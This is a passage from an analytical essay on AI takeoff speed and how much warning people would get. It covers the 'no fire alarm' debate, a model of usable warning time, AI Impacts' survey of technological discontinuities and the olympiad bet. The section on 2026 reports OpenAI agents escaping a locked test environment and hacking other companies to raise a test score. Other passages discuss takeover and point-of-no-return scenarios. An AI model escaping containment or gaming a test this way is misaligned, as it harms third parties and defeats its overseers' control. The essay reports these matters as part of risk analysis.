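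These examples show that a group can act on evidence that people still dispute, though not necessarily in time. Yudkowsky's picture of a group unable to act leaves out this possibility. Grace admitted that the process did not look obviously up to the challenge of AI. In a footnote, she added that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that the moment for coordinated action would come too late.

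Yudkowsky wanted people to act despite their discomfort, since it would never go away, while Grace wanted them to ask how far the fear of looking silly had biased their judgment, correct for it, and then go by the evidence. In her view, someone who honestly thinks the risk is small should not take urgent action just because there will never be an alarm.

She also pointed out that people build fire alarms, and other people make the rule that everyone must leave when they ring. Those who write such a rule don't risk looking frightened, because they do it years before any fire and far away from it. For AI, she suggested choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting respected institutions to agree on what precautions should follow when AI reached them, and publishing how close it had come. She thought an announcement that the physicist Stephen Hawking was worried about AI worked more like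 a fire alarm than AlphaGo did, because Hawking had taken responsibility for the judgment and others could cite him.

### The lesson people drew from COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a recent example for this argument, and Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used it to ask how much a slow takeoff would help. In a slow takeoff, people can learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that something is wrong. Krakovna (2020) wrote in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them.

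The lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, did not carry over well to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Experts had warned of such an outbreak for years. Most Western countries still failed to stock up on protective equipment and tests, though they had at least a month to do so while the disease spread in China. As late as March 2020, many people said it was just like the flu. To respond in time, people had to act before there was agreement and risk appearing to overreact. Krakovna expected the same to happen with AI even in a slow takeoff, and said it wasn't clear to her that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

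Some readers objected that a pandemic is more like a fast takeoff because it overwhelms countries within weeks. Krakovna replied that the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while the general lack of readiness before 2020 was more relevant to a slow one. This seems right, and governments' record before 2020 is worse because they had plenty of time to prepare.

Krakovna later returned to the subject with mixed evidence. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas. Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings like those they have seen before. The faster reaction is evidence against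 the law of continued failure, but such improvement would help with AI only if early accidents resemble the later danger and leave people time to try again.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The incident looks a lot like a warning sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training its models.

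A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI's abilities growing faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such work. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed it (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026).

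In September, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call.

Yudkowsky predicted that when AGI lacked only its last piece, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be publishing articles about the folly of worrying, and that any general panic would be about relatively trivial dangers. Nearly the opposite has happened. People who run the laboratories have publicly named loss of control as a danger, and more than a thousand of their employees have put their names to that warning. He thought the fear of looking foolish would stop such people from speaking up, but they have already taken that risk. He could answer that the last piece is not yet in sight and that they may change their minds again.

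The letter also fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had said that the function of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge. Schulman and the other signers were trying to create it themselves rather than waiting for a machine to do something undeniable.

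Warnings from AI workers have not produced the agreement that Yudkowsky said would never come. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the workers' letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not say that it was time to slow down, and people who agree that the tools are needed can still disagree about when to use them. In that sense the warning signs are still open to dispute, even though the people closest to the technology are now pointing to them.

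Embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A fire alarm works because each person in the building is glad to leave once the others do. If each laboratory would rather keep going whatever its rivals do, it can keep going even when it knows that everyone is worried and that everyone else knows this too. Vinge had described this problem in 1993, but Yudkowsky's essay hardly touches it. The laboratories would need an agreement they could check and enforce, and arranging one takes longer than sounding an alarm.

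This supports his case for starting early. Nine years after the essay, the signers said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development in a coordinated way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that without groundwork it would be too late to coordinate when the need came. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also reproduced OpenAI's statement of support. The company believed that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

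## How takeoff assumptions turn into months or years of warning

Any agreement to slow AI down takes time to reach, so a lot depends on how long people have between recognizing the danger and facing it. Let $C_r$ be the level of capability at which enough people recognize that AI is becoming dangerous, and $C_d$ the level at which it is dangerous. The warning, $W$, is the time AI takes to climb from $C_r$ to $C_d$. If people need a time $R$ to agree on a response and carry it out, including whatever they lose to hesitation and dispute, the usable warning is

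$$U = W - R.$$

If $U$ is negative, the response comes too late.

The length of $W$ depends on how fast capability grows along the way. If AI at level $C$ improves at a rate $f(C)$, a small gain $dC$ takes a time $dC/f(C)$. Adding up these times gives

$$W = \int_{C_r}^{C_d} \frac{dC}{f(C)}.$$

Toby Ord uses the same integral in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) to work out how long a self-improving AI would need to reach a given level.

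### The same distance on three curves

The levels and response time in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the dangerous level is 16 times the recognized level, and capability is doubling once a year at recognition. If we set $C_r = 1$, the starting growth rate is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 a year.

If growth stays exponential, AI needs four doublings of a year each, so the warning lasts four years. If growth is instead proportional to the square of capability, starting at the same rate, then

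$$W = \int_1^{16} \frac{dC}{0.693\,C^2} = \frac{1}{0.693}\left(1 - \frac{1}{16}\right) \approx 1.35 \text{ years}.$$

Squared growth may be too steep. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models AI that has taken over all AI research, and includes a case where software quality grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power of 1.39. This exponent gives a middle case, though software quality is not the same as dangerous capability.

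| Growth after recognition | Months for each doubling | Warning | Left after a two-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years | 2 years |
| Proportional to $C^{1.39}$ | 10.5, 8.0, 6.1, 4.7 | 2.4 years | 5 months |
| Proportional to $C^2$ | 8.7, 4.3, 2.2, 1.1 | 1.35 years | none (8 months late) |

All three curves are continuous, but the same two-year response succeeds comfortably on one and fails on another. The squared curve can describe recursive self-improvement, so recursive self-improvement doesn't require a jump.

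Progress in image generation was continuous and fast. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, which train an image-making network against one that learns to detect fakes, produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic, although no project was far better than the one before.

Under squared growth, the height of the dangerous level hardly affects warning time, because AI covers the last stretch so quickly. Raising that level from 16 to 1,024 adds six years of warning under exponential growth but only about a month under squared growth. Recognizing the danger one doubling sooner adds a year under exponential growth and seventeen months under squared growth. If growth is squared, early recognition therefore matters much more than whether the dangerous level is higher than people think.

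The time to act may also run out earlier, at Kokotajlo's point of no return. In one example from *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and rivals will release their own versions before anyone can convince them of the risk. In another, weaker AIs are so profitable that political opposition prevents a slowdown. If the point of no return comes at level 8 instead of 16, people lose a year of warning under exponential growth and a month under squared growth.

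### Telling the curves apart

People can't tell how much usable warning they have unless they know which curve AI is following, and the curves are similar at first. Six months after recognition, capability is 1.41 on the exponential curve and 1.53 on the squared curve, a difference of 8%. After a year the levels are 2 and 3.3. That gap would be hard to miss, but on the squared curve only four months remain.

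*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats telling acceleration from steady exponential growth as a statistical problem, since a growth law without randomness can't show how early an observer could do it. Ord is pessimistic about detecting an explosion from its early stages. He argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way, because faster growth later can make up for slower growth now. Existing measures of intelligence are also rough, and near the borderline a tiny difference can change the outcome completely.

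If two particular systems mark the recognized and dangerous levels of capability, the time between them is the same on every scale. The choice of scale does matter for a claim like "sixteen times as capable", which is meaningless without a specified scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

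Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose squared growth happens in three-month rounds, and the level at the start of each round determines the gain. AI then passes the dangerous level in the eighth round, after two years instead of 1.35 years. However, that round takes it from 9.3 to 24.2, so there is little chance to observe AI just below the dangerous level.

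People outside the laboratory may see even larger steps. If a developer on the smooth squared curve released its best model every six months, the public would see levels 1, 1.5 and 3.3, and AI would pass level 16 before the next release.

Outsiders lose more warning time if the leading developer keeps its best system secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world even in a gradual takeoff. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. If AI sped up progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead did then.

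Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument. When everyone speeds up, a lead measured in years shrinks, so the leader has to do a large share of all the research to stay as far ahead. But even a short lead affects warning. If the second-best system is six months behind, anyone who can see only that system has six months less notice, which leaves ten months on the squared curve.

### Jumps that remove warning and jumps that give it

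A jump that takes AI from below the recognized level to above the dangerous one gives no warning, however slowly AI improved beforehand, so only preparations people had already made could help. A jump that lands between the two levels leaves some time, and may itself alert people. If AI jumps to level 4, two years remain under exponential growth and about three months under squared growth.

Aryeh Englander suggested in *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* that a jump in AI capability may alert people who would have gotten used to smooth, slow progress. If he was right, the level at which people recognize the danger depends partly on how AI gets there. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at level 16. A jump to level 2 alarms everyone, but people who live through steady growth aren't alarmed until level 8. If the level then doubles every year, the jump leaves three years of warning and the smooth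 path leaves one.

Experiments on climate change give some support to the idea that people adapt in this way. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), people thought climate change had a greater impact when they saw binary data than when they saw continuous data, such as mean temperature, with an equivalent trend. The binary data seemed to create the illusion of a sudden shift. These people were judging climate data, though, and an AI that takes over someone's job is harder to overlook than a small rise in mean temperature.

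People might also notice every change and become less worried. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum post, argues that each more capable AI that causes no catastrophe makes concern look more alarmist. The post contrasts this with the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger with a clear threshold that scientists investigated before crossing. If AI capability increases gradually, researchers may take each small step without such a check. The risks can still add up. With an independent 1% chance of disaster at each of fifty steps, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. The post nonetheless judges a slow takeoff safer on the whole, partly because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem in time.

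The rate of progress can also change suddenly while capability rises continuously. Sammy Martin explored this in *Modelling Continuous Progress* with a simple model that varied how abruptly self-improvement begins and how strong it is. Takeoff was much slower when self-improvement was weak, even if it began fairly abruptly. With strong self-improvement, even most of the continuous scenarios steepened quite suddenly.

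Martin then assumed that the model applied to the world economy, which Martin called "irresponsible". In a gradual case, output doubled in nine years, then in four, and then in about one, which passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. In the abrupt case, output took 23 years to double, then another 23, and then about one. The gradual case's thirteen years of unusual growth would be a long warning, but this result comes from a single choice of settings, the second Martin tried.

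### Shortening the response

AIs just short of AGI might shorten the response by speeding up research, as Englander also suggested. On the squared curve, people would have to carry out the two-year response about one and a half times as fast to finish before AI became dangerous.

Faster research might not be enough to respond in time. If the response takes eighteen months of persuasion and negotiation followed by six months of research, it would still be nearly two months late even if the research were instant. Ord also expects self-improving AI to speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Englander's suggestion is most useful if people have already agreed on what to do and lack only a technical solution.

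Some people who expect continuous progress hope to deal with dangerous AIs as they appear. Each new system would be only slightly more capable than the ones monitoring it, and AIs that turned against people would fail at first, so developers could shut them down and learn from the mistake. Continuity makes this more plausible but does not guarantee it. Developers who discover that an AI has the wrong goals may still not know how to build one with the right goals. If the flawed AIs mostly follow instructions, companies may keep selling them because they are profitable, until the AIs are collectively too powerful to control.

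Martin argued in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* that how long progress takes matters more than whether it is continuous. A commenter disagreed, arguing that jumps determine which research plans can work. For example, weaker AIs might supervise slightly stronger ones through a rapid but continuous takeoff, but probably not across a large jump. Both points can be true, since a method that works in principle still fails if nobody has time to implement it.

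In a discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, a post about how beliefs on continuity shape views of AI safety, one reader imagined a new algorithm that improves smoothly from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, and doubted that continuity would help. The author replied that the developers could still watch the training and stop it partway. Their response would take minutes rather than years, but only if they had set up the monitoring and decided when to stop before training began. The author thought an earlier, smaller disaster might persuade them to do so. The reader expected people to waste even two years of warning, because the safety problems would be too hard to solve in that time and competition would rule out a pause.

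## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in the history of technology

People would get no warning if AI jumped past the dangerous level in one step, so it matters how often technologies make such jumps. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this largely from examples they happened to remember. AI Impacts wanted a base rate for jumps across technologies in general, before considering what is special about AI. It began publishing case studies around the start of 2015 and reported its main results in April 2020.

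### Counting a jump in years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for steep graphs, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *Discover* magazine reported that they also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. For each case they investigated, they looked for a measure with a usable record, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. They then estimated how fast the measure had been improving before each new data point.

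AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of the calculation. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in 5 years, so the invention counts as a 95-year discontinuity:

$$\frac{800-600}{2} - 5 = 95.$$

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "large" if it is at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke from that trend. Many large discontinuities were not robust. For example, estimates of how many books Western Europe produced come only every fifty or a hundred years and fluctuate a lot, so a point a century ahead of the best-fitting curve isn't very surprising.

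This way of counting can miss events that would surprise people. Because it subtracts the time that has passed, a hundred years of stagnation followed by a hundred years' worth of progress in a day counts as no discontinuity. It also gives small values to jumps in fields that are already advancing quickly. If AI capability doubles every year, a sixteenfold leap could take AI from a level that worries nobody to a dangerous one, but it would count as four years at most, and AI Impacts recorded only jumps of ten years or more.

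### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, although its update post also gives the number as 37. It found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and the other 53 caused smaller or less clear ones.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
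| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
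| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. The chance of one in any given year was only about 0.1% per trend, but on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress. The 14% figure is more useful for thinking about warning, because it means that if someone picks a level on one of these trends, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that technology passed it in a large robust jump rather than gradually.

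That chance is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed to have sudden jumps. AI Impacts says that its 32% can at best inform an upper bound, and nobody knows how much lower the true rate is.

Many of the jumps were also in things that did not matter much. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about five times as heavy as any before it. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that its holds were never full and it ran at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

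In AI Impacts' totals, the 16 trends that tracked features of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts counted no large jumps among the six trends that most closely measured what a product was for. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in whatever people are trying to improve, although six trends is a small sample.

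The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the trend someone expects. The ship was 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, so a forecaster who trusted it would soon have been badly wrong. AI capability would also follow a hyperbola if its growth rate were proportional to its own square.

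### Nuclear weapons

The largest of the ten jumps was in explosive power per unit of weight. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken about eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and at more than 3,000 under other reasonable assumptions.

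Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argued that the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky had used as an analogy for self-improving AI, explains very little of the jump in explosive power. Explosives improved so abruptly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The history of explosives therefore gives no particular support to the idea that AI will take off like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

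In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace added that weak nuclear weapons were not a practical first step, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that very weak ones are possible, and that the United States later built one with the force of only ten tons of TNT. But even that weapon may have been very powerful for its weight, and this measure takes weight into account.

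Nuclear weapons did not bring a sudden jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Including development costs, the bombs cost about $111,000 per ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post, estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred bombs, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

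Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested that finding measures that don't change abruptly can help people avoid surprises. But such a measure helps only if people can tell from it when a dangerous ability will arrive. Cost per ton of explosive power would have been a poor choice, because a government that tracked it through 1945 would have seen nothing alarming, even though one plane could by then destroy a city.

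Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and from about 1939 most physicists came to think a nuclear bomb was plausible, so people who followed the physics had about six years of warning. Nobody could have gotten that warning by extrapolating from the history of explosives.

### Jumps that people could have seen coming

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a converted bomber, averaging 106 knots, around four times the speed of the best liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

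Airplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' first airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that record-setting liners reached in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the ocean. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time airplanes had a range of 1,600 miles, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all that progress entered the Atlantic record on one day. In the record for airspeed alone, AI Impacts found just one jump of more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

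The transatlantic flight of 1919 probably astonished few people who followed aviation, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing and several teams were preparing to try.

Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, which traveled at roughly 10,000 knots and cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that this jump equaled around 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

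The physics of missiles made some such jump unavoidable if a missile was to cross the ocean at all. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If it leaves at 45 degrees with a forward speed of $u$, and we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it travels

$$R = \frac{2u^2}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 1,600 miles, $u$ is about 3,550 meters per second, or 6,900 knots. The Lockheed Constellation, an airplane that set a record in 1945, had crossed at 288 knots. A missile slow enough to keep the jump below a hundred years would have fallen into the sea after less than 300 kilometers.

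Grace pointed out that someone watching rockets could therefore have predicted the jump. Rockets were improving faster than airplanes, and once their speed implied an intercontinental range, the record for crossing the Atlantic was bound to jump. Germany's V-2 rocket had already reached an altitude of 85 kilometers in 1942, fifteen years before the R-7. Someone who tracked only the fastest way to deliver a bomb across the ocean would have seen airplanes improve slightly each decade, then a sudden jump when the missile arrived.

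The telegraph fits the same pattern, because people were already using it on land when ships still carried every message across the Atlantic. Four of the ten large jumps were in Atlantic crossings, and in each a fast technology had been improving or spreading elsewhere until it could span the ocean. An AI might likewise become very skilled at individual tasks while still too unreliable to work alone for long. If its reliability then passed some threshold, all those skills could start to matter at once. Testing the skills and the reliability separately would give people some notice of this, which they would not get from measuring only how much work AI did on its own.

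In the discussion of a later survey of technologies, one reader complained that with enough hindsight a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost anything. Such a curve is no help if only a few specialists were watching it and they didn't know what it would lead to. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. The objection applies only partly to missiles, because the formula for range was old and a military planner in 1950 could have used it. No such formula connects an AI's performance in tests to the point where it becomes dangerous.

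### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts looked at only two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. Ratings rose so steadily that a four-year jump in 2008 stands out, and part of that jump came from faster computers. Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov during this period, and the match made news around the world. People were surprised that a machine had passed the best human, which steady progress will also bring about on some particular day.

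The other case was ImageNet, an annual competition for programs that label pictures. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the labels wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates this jump to three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. Two earlier years of data are too few to show which measure is right.

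AlexNet was a small jump by AI Impacts' count, but it changed the field by persuading many researchers to take up deep learning. Another reader of the later survey considered a hypothetical secret government AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about a trillion dollars when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The reader calculated that this ten-thousandfold leap would have been slightly under four years ahead of trend, because computing for AI was growing so fast at the time, and took this as a reason to expect no large discontinuity from spending. But if such a project had succeeded, it would have been a complete surprise to everyone outside it.

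### What AI Impacts knew in 2018

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which AI Impacts published in February 2018, described the base rate for large jumps as "extremely low". AI Impacts had by then verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress and knew of several other likely ones. People sometimes cite the project as evidence that technology hardly ever jumps, but that is closer to what AI Impacts believed in 2018 than to what it had found by 2020.

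Two years later, Grace wrote that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had thought they were rare because so many suggested examples turned out to be smooth. Better suggestions then came in, and the team also found jumps it had not been looking for. The count of jumps equal to more than ten years of progress had risen from about five to 63, although only 15 of those were robust.

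In its 2018 review, AI Impacts considered eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception to the low base rate, including the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and found none of them convincing. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, said she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question expected a sudden local takeoff.

One argument for a sudden jump was that a project that has built a single AGI can run many copies of it at little extra cost, so the world might go from no AGIs to a huge number almost overnight. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse one. Copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger, but it cannot create one. This is right if slightly worse AIs are already running on those machines. People who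 expect a sudden takeoff deny that, so the reply will persuade only those who already agree with Christiano that weaker versions will come first.

Another argument was that steady technical progress can still suddenly change what people can do, as when a slowly improving boat becomes able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with a hypothetical example in which present guns fire bullets at 100 meters per second, but guns would be a hundred times more useful if their bullets traveled at just over 500. Gunmakers would then spend heavily to reach that speed, and would keep doing so until the new gun cost nearly a hundred times as much as the old one. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would get about the same value for money as before.

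This works only if the gunmakers see the threshold in advance, and in the one real case AI Impacts offered, the developers did not. Nuclear weapons cost about as much per unit of explosive power as ordinary bombs. But Grace had noted in 2015 that a few years before the first bomb, not even physicists generally thought one possible, so nobody had been waiting for it to become cost-effective before building it. Cost-effectiveness is also an odd thing to watch for signs of danger, because a bomb's expense does not reduce the damage it does to a city.

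A third argument was that intelligence might rest on one simple method, and that whoever found it would leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and since jumps are rare, simple inventions can't cause them very often. It said it would change its mind if someone gave a strong reason to think intelligence unusually simple and showed that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. This reply depends heavily on jumps being rare, so the 2020 results weakened it somewhat, though they gave no evidence that intelligence is simple.

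### A survey that did not look for jumps

Because AI Impacts had looked for trends with jumps, it couldn't use them to estimate how common jumps are among technologies in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to find out in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other reasons, read about each one, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 of the technologies (24%) "big".

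Sempere used no fixed threshold in years and relied on his own reading, mostly of Wikipedia. He admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. In the comments, an AI Impacts researcher compared his results with theirs. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, nearly all of which Sempere had marked as big jumps, and had found discontinuities in three. If the same proportion held for all 12 of his big jumps, four or five would be discontinuities. Sempere had independently guessed four, or about 10% of the 50 after rounding up. The rough agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, though eight cases are too few to settle much.

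Perhaps 10% of technologies have a large, clear jump at some point in their history, compared with AI Impacts' figure of 32% for trends that people had picked out as promising. Sempere thought 10% might be too low, because AI Impacts' standard for a robust jump excludes cases with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

For AI he raised the estimate to 30%, with about a 2% chance in each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He described this as a rough judgment that he might change with more thought. On those numbers, the chance of a jump within any ten years is

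$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.98^{10}) \approx 5\%.$$

He noted that the estimate might hold only while people do the research. This is a serious limitation, because recursive self-improvement would begin at about the point where the estimate stops holding.

### A new technology on a steeper curve

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, thought the inquiry slightly missed the point of disagreement. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares said the central question was whether progress would come mainly from existing systems getting better or from new kinds of system that improve much more steeply from the start. He thought this was more central than whether an AI's abilities would jump while it was learning. His example was AlphaZero, whose learning curve had no great jump. DeepMind had rebuilt the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, and the new system learned far faster. Soares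 thought such a system might one day surpass all of human knowledge in an afternoon.

Grace answered that she, too, meant one system doing much better than the last. If a new system overtook humanity in an afternoon, it would count as a discontinuity on her measure. But AI Impacts' data also include steeper curves that start barely above the old ones. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars were not much faster. After that the land speed record, which had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, rose by 164 miles an hour a year. Anyone who noticed the first jet cars matching piston-engined cars could have guessed that the record would start rising faster. When AI Impacts treated the record as a single trend, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress.

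Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump is often the beginning of faster progress, and people who see one should no longer rely on the old trend to estimate how much time they have.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how short that time can be. The best-known theory seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when, in 1986, researchers found a new kind of material that reached the limit. This discovery was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace thought it was surprising mainly because of what the material was made of. In 1987, researchers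 found a superconductor that worked at 90 kelvin, which would have taken well over another century at the old pace.

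## Whether AI progress since 2020 has been gradual

AI Impacts reported its count of historical jumps in April 2020, a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-3. It had only two AI trends to work with. Researchers now have much better measurements of AI, which bear directly on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky predicted the following years more accurately.

### The olympiad odds

During their debate in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that one of them thought much more likely than the other did. The best they found was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. Christiano put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of the year.

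A DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2024. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. According to a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. Christiano had thought it least likely that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem six, the hardest that year by his rule.

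Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had:

$$\frac{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Yudkowsky})}{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Christiano})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2.$$

On this reckoning, someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now place two-thirds of their trust in Yudkowsky and one-third in Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have favored Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1. One reader thought that doubling the odds in Yudkowsky's favor was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a shift of about 5%. Christiano more or less agreed.

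Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. His theory allows for jumps in neglected fields, so a jump in theorem proving would not have refuted it.

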